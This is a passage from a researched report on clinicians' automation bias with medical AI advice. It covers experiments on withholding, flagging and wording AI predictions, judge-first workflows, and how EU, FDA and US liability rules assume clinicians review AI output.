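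Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took missing AI output as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. The order of the cases could have contributed too, because the unaided cases always came first. However, missed treatments did not rise for the model's correct predictions. Withholding added little time, as the median for the whole survey was 20 minutes with it and 19 without.

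### What a real withholding rule would have to achieve

The team used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. This let them study how clinicians react when a prediction is withheld separately from how well a rule finds errors. A deployed system has to work without the true diagnoses. Its rule must estimate which predictions are wrong, for example from the model's own confidence, so it will hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

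The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurately a rule must identify wrong predictions for withholding them to help. Withholding a wrong prediction raised treatment accuracy by five points, from 50% to 55%. When the model was right, clinicians were accurate 81% of the time if they saw every score and 76% of the time alone, so withholding a correct prediction would lower accuracy by about five points, or more if the missing score itself misleads them. Withholding therefore helps only if more than half of the withheld predictions are wrong. For diagnostic accuracy, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 40%. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time, the predictions the rule withholds must be four or five times as likely to be wrong as the average prediction.

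Systematic bias makes it harder to decide when to show AI advice. The 2023 trial's pneumonia model gave a high score to everyone over 80, and a rule based on confidence would still have shown those scores. A hospital that had found the problem could set the tool to show no pneumonia score for patients over 80, so doctors would not have to remember the problem. But if clinicians undertreat when no score appears, the patients for whom the model works badly would also be undertreated.

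### Whether earlier experience with decision support helps

At the end of the survey, 78 of the 259 clinicians said they had used a clinical decision support tool before. When the AI withheld predictions, the rate of missed treatments in this group was 37%, compared with 35% when they worked without the AI. Among the other 181 clinicians, it was 43%, compared with 30% without the AI. Treatment accuracy returned to its unaided level only in the experienced group.

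Experience may teach clinicians that the absence of a prediction means nothing, but this comparison can't establish that. The researchers ran no significance tests on it because the groups were too small. Only 37 experienced clinicians had predictions withheld, and the interval around their 37% runs from 24% to 52%. Part of the difference also arises because the experienced group missed more treatments to begin with.

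The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male, and more often physicians than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession alone probably does not explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about the same amount among physicians (11 points) as among the others (10 points). Age could matter, as could something the survey did not record, such as an interest in technology. The survey question also did not establish what clinicians knew about AI, because a clinical decision support tool can be as simple as a drug interaction warning.

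### A traffic light for each recommendation

A gentler alternative to hiding doubtful advice is to show all advice and mark what looks unreliable. Qazi and colleagues, who ran the Pakistani trial of planted errors, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating of each recommendation with a red, orange or green light.

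According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the software averages the three. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy is 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85% and give a red light, while ratings of 98%, 97% and 93% average 96% and give an orange one. One of the three models also generated the recommendation, so only two of the ratings come from other models.

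Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of that gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. Because the 7.6 points is an average, some physicians could still have abandoned sound advice after seeing a red light on it. The trial can't separate the effects of the light and the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both. Sessions lasted about 75 minutes in both groups, so the gain did not depend on extra time. A hospital would have to pay for three more model ratings on every recommendation.

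Planted errors probably make the light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted mistakes that the models might not have made themselves, which gave the raters a good chance of spotting them. A natural error is probably harder to spot, because the advising model produced it and the other two may be prone to the same mistake. Suppose each rater gives high confidence to 20% of wrong recommendations. All three would then give high confidence to only 0.8% of wrong recommendations (0.2³) if their lapses were independent, but to 20% if they all missed the same errors.

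The three models could easily share a bias against one group of patients, because language models learn from much the same kinds of text. If all three favour a diagnosis of depression when a vague history describes a Black patient, the light will be orange, the same colour as for most sound advice. That would give a physician an extra reason to accept the biased diagnosis. The threshold for red doesn't help either, because it is based on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, which is an average over all kinds of cases.

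### Findings instead of instructions

The wording of AI advice is easier to change than the model. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested the effect of wording in 2021 on 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada. Each clinician read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the men's race and religion at random.

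Some clinicians decided without AI whether to call the police. The others got advice from a language model, either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. The advice came as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence.

Clinicians showed no bias without AI advice. When biased advice came as an instruction, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for White men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. When the advice came as a flag, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1.

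Flags also appeared to weaken good advice. An instruction from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians did so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by 1.57. Chance could explain the gap, but softer wording would be expected to have a weaker effect. The experiment could not count missed emergencies because it measured how race, religion and advice affected clinicians' choices, not whether those choices were right.

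It is also unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags but ignored the biased one's. The researchers suggest that the biased model recommended the police too often to be believable. If so, the flags' wording let clinicians act on a suspicion they already had, and they might not have become suspicious if the bias had appeared less often. The two formats also differed in more than wording. Clinicians in the flag groups saw no flag when the model judged a call safe, while those in the instruction groups always got a recommendation.

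The 2023 trial of biased models suggests that descriptive wording isn't enough. The models' scores showed how likely a disease was without recommending any action, but the biased models still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points.

### Showing how unsure the model is

Showing clinicians a number for the model's confidence should help them discount weak advice, provided that they use the number. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. The screen showed the AI's confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if it was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings with confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those with confidence of 60% to 65%. A few points of confidence hardly justify such a jump, so the radiologists were probably responding more to the triangle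 than to the number, and a traffic-light display has similar cut-offs.

Showing an AI's uncertainty can also increase reviewers' trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed outlines that an AI had drawn around diseased tissue on spinal scans. When the display included the AI's uncertainty, average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds and trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5. Residents' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. Physicians also rated the outlines themselves as slightly better. The display may have helped them find the doubtful areas faster, or it may have reassured them into checking less. Review times and trust ratings can't show which happened. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* distinguishes trust, which is a belief about a system, from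 appropriate reliance, which means using its advice when the advice is right.

Conformal prediction, a more formal approach, shows the clinician a list of possible diagnoses instead of one. The list contains the right diagnosis at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%. To achieve this rate, the developer runs the model on a separate set of patients with known diagnoses, scores how poorly each true diagnosis fits the model's output, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of the true diagnoses meet. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis that meets the cut-off, and a long list indicates uncertainty.

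The 90% is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over all patients, as *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) explains. Suppose the list contains the right diagnosis for 94% of 900 patients and 54% of another 100. That makes 846 plus 54, or 900 out of 1,000, so the guarantee holds even though the list misses the right diagnosis for nearly half of the smaller group. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each group, but has to know which groups to separate and have enough diagnosed patients in each.

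Longer lists also leave more of the work to the doctor. It is still unclear how they affect decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that there is no clear account of how such lists compare with other ways of showing uncertainty.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In the heart-sound trial, cognitive forcing (recording a judgement before seeing the AI's) neither improved accuracy nor helped participants notice that the AI was failing. In other studies, it seems to reduce the AI's influence whether the AI is right or wrong.

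*Who Goes First?* shows the trade-off most clearly. Eight of its 19 radiologists had to make provisional diagnoses before seeing the AI's output. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% among the 11 who saw the flags from the start. On the findings that experts agree on most easily, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are rough because the study had so few radiologists. If they hold, judging first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and across all findings it was wrong 6% of the time.

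The radiologists who judged first mostly ignored the AI. They revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements and called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also felt the AI slowed them down, although measured times were similar.

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found no clear difference in final accuracy between physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before giving their own first answer and those who saw it after. The study asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs. The two groups' final accuracy differed by about two percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from nine points in favor of one group to five in favor of the other.

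Even so, more physicians counted as "deferential" when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, when a language model explained the suggestion. Xu describes this in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* as a form of automation bias visible even among physicians.

Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right, but this label is weak evidence that a physician relied on the AI. Each physician saw just two or three photographs on which the AI was wrong, and unaided physicians named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would get two such photographs wrong 78% of the time and would usually count as deferential. The low unaided accuracy also weakens the study's finding that wrong advice did not harm physicians, because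 they had little accuracy to lose.

When the advice is mostly good, clinicians who judge a case before seeing it can take longer and benefit less. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. The physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The difference between the two AI scores could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). They took 631 seconds per case, against 688 for those who judged first, which was not a significant difference. It became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, which raised the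 judge-first time to 723 seconds.

The AI's second opinion was also not fully independent, because physicians who judged first pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A physician could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. Software could avoid the problem by generating the AI's list before giving the AI the physician's answers.

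Even an independent AI answer can make clinicians too confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read each mammogram alone and then again with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, mostly upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing them a second time.

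### Prompting doctors when they disagree with the AI

A prompt at the moment of disagreement might get doctors to reconsider without making them dismiss the AI. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 physicians in China. The physicians diagnosed each of ten written cases before seeing GPT-5.2's answer, and could revise their diagnosis if the two differed. The researchers told one group that they bore full responsibility for the result, and a second group that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group got reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group got no messages about responsibility.

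Final accuracy was 72% with the reminders and 59% in the control group, a difference of 12.5 points (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Full responsibility made almost no difference (60%), and equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy (50%). The groups' first diagnoses had been about equally accurate. Physicians in the reminder and equal-responsibility groups revised their answers at similar rates, so those with reminders seem to have chosen better when to revise. Each group had 24 physicians, so the result needs repeating.

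The reminders did not make the task feel more burdensome, but the task lasted only ten cases, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore such reminders over time. Even doctors who heed every reminder could miss errors they share with the AI, because the software moved straight on to the next case when the two agreed. If doctors and a model both tend to miss heart failure in women, the reminder will not appear for many of the patients who need it most.

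## What regulation and liability assume about clinicians' review

Some physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment saw an on-screen message that they alone would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. In a hospital, responsibility depends on regulators, licensing boards and courts. All of them rely on clinicians to review AI output, but they differ on what clinicians need to know to do this and who must provide that information.

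### The EU's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists what a reviewer of a "high-risk" system should be able to do. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, this category includes AI-enabled medical devices, though purely ancillary features can sometimes be excluded.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

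Detecting unexpected performance is probably the hardest of these tasks, and few participants in the heart-sound trial managed it. The Act doesn't define "effectively" or set a measure for it, so one developer could test whether clinicians catch the system's errors while another only describes the likely errors in a manual.

Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and a doctor can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on developers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias, and that an awareness requirement is difficult to enforce. For example, a developer can't fix the problem of a hospital allowing its radiologists too little time per scan. An inspector who confirms that the manual mentions automation bias still can't check whether radiologists keep it in mind as they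 work.

Hospitals also have duties under the Act. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, they will probably count mainly as "deployers", the Act's word for organisations that use AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people, they must inform the developer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Deployers therefore share the work of finding failures with the doctors who read individual scans.

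Hospitals learn about a system's failures mainly through its instructions for use. Article 15 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to cover, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. A clinician would need this information to recognise a systematic bias. But developers may disagree about when it is appropriate to include it, and the hospital still has to get it to the doctors who use the tool.

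None of these high-risk duties applied to medical devices in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, had postponed them. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately.

The duties could also shrink before then. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows a new provision for products that other EU safety laws already cover. It lets the European Commission limit the developer's duties, including those in Article 14, where the other law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where this applies. The provision does not extend to Article 26, so the Commission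 cannot use it to relax the hospital's duty to assign competent reviewers.

A more drastic change was also under discussion. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would have exempted medical devices from most of the Act. The Omnibus did not adopt that approach. Medical devices stayed in the part of the Act where its requirements apply directly, as Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence* confirms. (Team-NB is an association of the bodies that certify medical devices.)

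### What hospitals must do about AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems of every risk level, including ambient scribes. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff. The Omnibus weakened this requirement, so organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

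According to *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the law prescribes no course, certificate or format, and the authorities don't routinely check an organisation's measures in advance. However, the regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed, and advises organisations to keep records of their measures.

Lawmakers had some reason not to demand a guaranteed result, since a 20-hour course did not make the Pakistani physicians reliable at catching planted errors. But from August 2028 a hospital will also need reviewers with the "necessary competence" for each high-risk device. A short general course might satisfy Article 4 without giving a radiologist that competence. Article 4 requires organisations to consider the groups of people on whom they use the AI, which gives a hospital a reason, but not an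 obligation, to teach staff about subgroup performance.

### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review AI advice can determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device in December 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on that exclusion is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

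Software must meet four criteria not to count as a medical device. It may not analyse medical images or signals, so AI that reads X-rays is still a device. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. Finally, the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which quotes the criterion.

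Software that meets all four criteria can reach hospitals without the FDA reviewing its accuracy, so the clinician's review partly replaces the agency's. But the review criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do. The statute doesn't require evidence that clinicians who look at the basis for recommendations then reject the bad ones. In the 2023 trial of biased models, heatmaps did not restore clinicians' accuracy.

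The law also assumes that a doctor's review improves the decision. Whether it does depends on the doctor, the tool and the patient, and deferring to a much more accurate tool can be the better choice.

The FDA issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a transcript. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA moved its objection to software for time-critical decisions into the independent-review criterion, reasoning that a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

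Treating time as part of the ability to review is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown made experts rely on the AI only slightly more. The guidance also leaves open which decisions are time-critical. A sepsis warning seems clearly time-critical, but a doctor with 30 patients to see may also have little time for less urgent decisions.

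Under another change, the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, according to Hooper Lundy. Developers therefore don't have to add bad alternatives to fill out a list, but a doctor may see one answer with no sign that others were possible.

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give clinicians background information, which the law firm Frier Levitt lists as the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm. Such a description could help. Doctors who read that the score Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted spending would have had the fact they needed to question it. But the physicians in Hussain's experiment could barely describe the validation details they had just read,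 so publishing the information doesn't ensure that clinicians use it.

### US rules on discrimination and disclosure

The US anti-discrimination rule *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) requires institutions to look for bias. It prohibits hospitals, clinics and practices that receive federal health funding from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers AI models as well as non-automated tools such as printed checklists.

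Since May 2025, these institutions have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty is ongoing, so checking a tool once, at purchase, isn't enough.

The duty to identify tools focuses on input variables. Read literally, it would not cover a chest X-ray model that receives only an image, because no input variable measures age, even though the model may estimate the patient's age from the image. Similarly, the cost-based score was racially biased even though it left out race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to these tools, but a hospital that only checks lists of input variables could miss them.

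The section on decision support tools was still in the code on 16 July 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that in October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated the provisions of the same regulation that expanded the definition of sex discrimination. The health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce those provisions.

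A hospital can reduce the risk from a tool more easily if it knows how the developer built it. HTI-1, a 2024 rule from the US health department, covered predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health record software. From January 2025, developers had to let users see how they had trained and tested these tools, including how well the training data represented different groups. The rule set no minimum level of performance. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Under the proposal, hospitals that wanted the information would have to negotiate with the vendor for it.

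### The physician as the responsible party

Professional rules are less divided about who is responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. In April 2024 it took the position that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm, as Ashoo reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026). In the same policy, the federation acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but says they must still interpret the output and justify their decisions.

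Doctors already treat blood tests and clinical guidelines this way, though few could reproduce them from scratch. Ashoo, a physician who writes about medical AI, agrees that the position made sense in 2024 but doubts that doctors can still do the checking it requires. To verify a language model's written answer, a doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. Looking up a citation is quick, but checking the conclusion can mean redoing the reasoning, in which case the AI has saved little work.

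Ashoo's objection is mainly about time and effort. But even a doctor who completed all these checks for one patient would not discover that the model gives patients of another race a different diagnosis.

### How liability can discourage overrides

Malpractice law could in principle encourage careful review by making doctors pay for careless mistakes. But a doctor who disagrees with an AI has to consider how the decision would look to a jury if it turned out to be wrong. Bettelheim (2026) reports in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that there are few legal precedents, so researchers have tested the question with mock jurors.

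The main study in that report is an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether the participant was told the AI's error rate. The table gives four results for the brain bleed.

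| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The share of participants who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist overruled a correct AI than when the radiologist missed the same bleed without AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was about six points lower than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

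Participants were more lenient when they were given information about error rates. Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to assume AI is always right until told otherwise. Alternatively, a low rate of missed bleeds may make the case look unusually difficult, which would also excuse the radiologist. An average error rate could mislead a jury as easily as it misleads a doctor. A radiologist who overrode an AI because it often fails on patients with pacemakers would need the error rate for those patients as a defence.

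In an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories in which a patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to blame physicians who reject AI advice. It also notes that court-appointed experts decide liability in some countries, so this evidence may not apply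 there.

These experiments leave out the false alarms that a doctor was right to dismiss. Juries never see those cases either, because a patient can win damages only after coming to harm, and this helps to explain the incentive. For instance, most of the patients whom Epic's newer sepsis model flagged did not have sepsis. A doctor who overrode every flag would usually be right about the diagnosis, but the legal risk would come from the patients who did have sepsis.

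Doctors can reduce that risk by ordering another test instead of overriding the AI. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. If a model gives too many false alarms for one group, patients in that group would get most of the unnecessary scans, even though their doctors suspected the AI was wrong.

All of this evidence is about jurors. None of the experiments measured whether doctors override AI less often because they fear a lawsuit, although that seems likely since doctors commonly worry about lawsuits already. The mock jurors also read short accounts, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

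The radiologist's workflow matters to jurors too. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group tested two versions of a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's feedback. Of the participants given the single-reading version, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% of those given the two-reading version (P = 0.0002). The group had used the same case in its previous work, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

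A hospital might adopt reading twice for legal reasons alone, because it looks more careful. But the radiologist missed the same bleed in both stories, and participants in the heart-sound trial were no more accurate when they judged first. A procedure can therefore help a doctor's defense in court even if it does not make the patient safer.

### Who should answer for errors

The best argument for holding the clinician responsible is that nobody else can stop a particular mistake before it reaches the patient. The cardiologist who took the history knows that this patient's cancer treatment is in the past, which a developer can't know. Licensing boards can also discipline doctors but not software companies. And if several parties share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others. Liu and Wu's results slightly support this worry, since sharing responsibility equally with the AI's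 developers may have made physicians less accurate.

Opponents reply that responsibility prevents errors only if the responsible person could have avoided them. A doctor usually sees too few patients to find a systematic bias, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't supply the missing information. It may only make the doctor distrust every output or order more tests. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. The researchers found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators.

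The American Medical Association took up this argument in November 2026, when it called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The association represents the people the shield would protect, which is a reason for caution about the shield but doesn't weaken the case for disclosure. Doctors are divided on liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's errors, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

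Much of this disagreement comes from treating all AI errors alike. A doctor who signs a note containing the false line "continue chemotherapy" had the information needed to catch the error, and a complete shield from liability would give the doctor less reason to read the note carefully. But if a model's pneumonia scores are too high for everyone over 80, a doctor who accepts one may have no sign that it is wrong. It makes more sense to put the duty to catch that error on the developer, who could have tested the model by age group, and on the hospital, which could have monitored it.

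Responsibility could depend partly on who knew about an AI model's limitations. If a hospital has discovered that the model's score is unreliable for patients over 80 and told its doctors, a doctor who accepts one of those scores without looking at the X-ray bears some of the blame. If the hospital kept the finding to itself, it should bear most of the blame. Even a hospital that warned its doctors should keep some responsibility, because it can have the score turned off for those patients and an individual doctor usually cannot.
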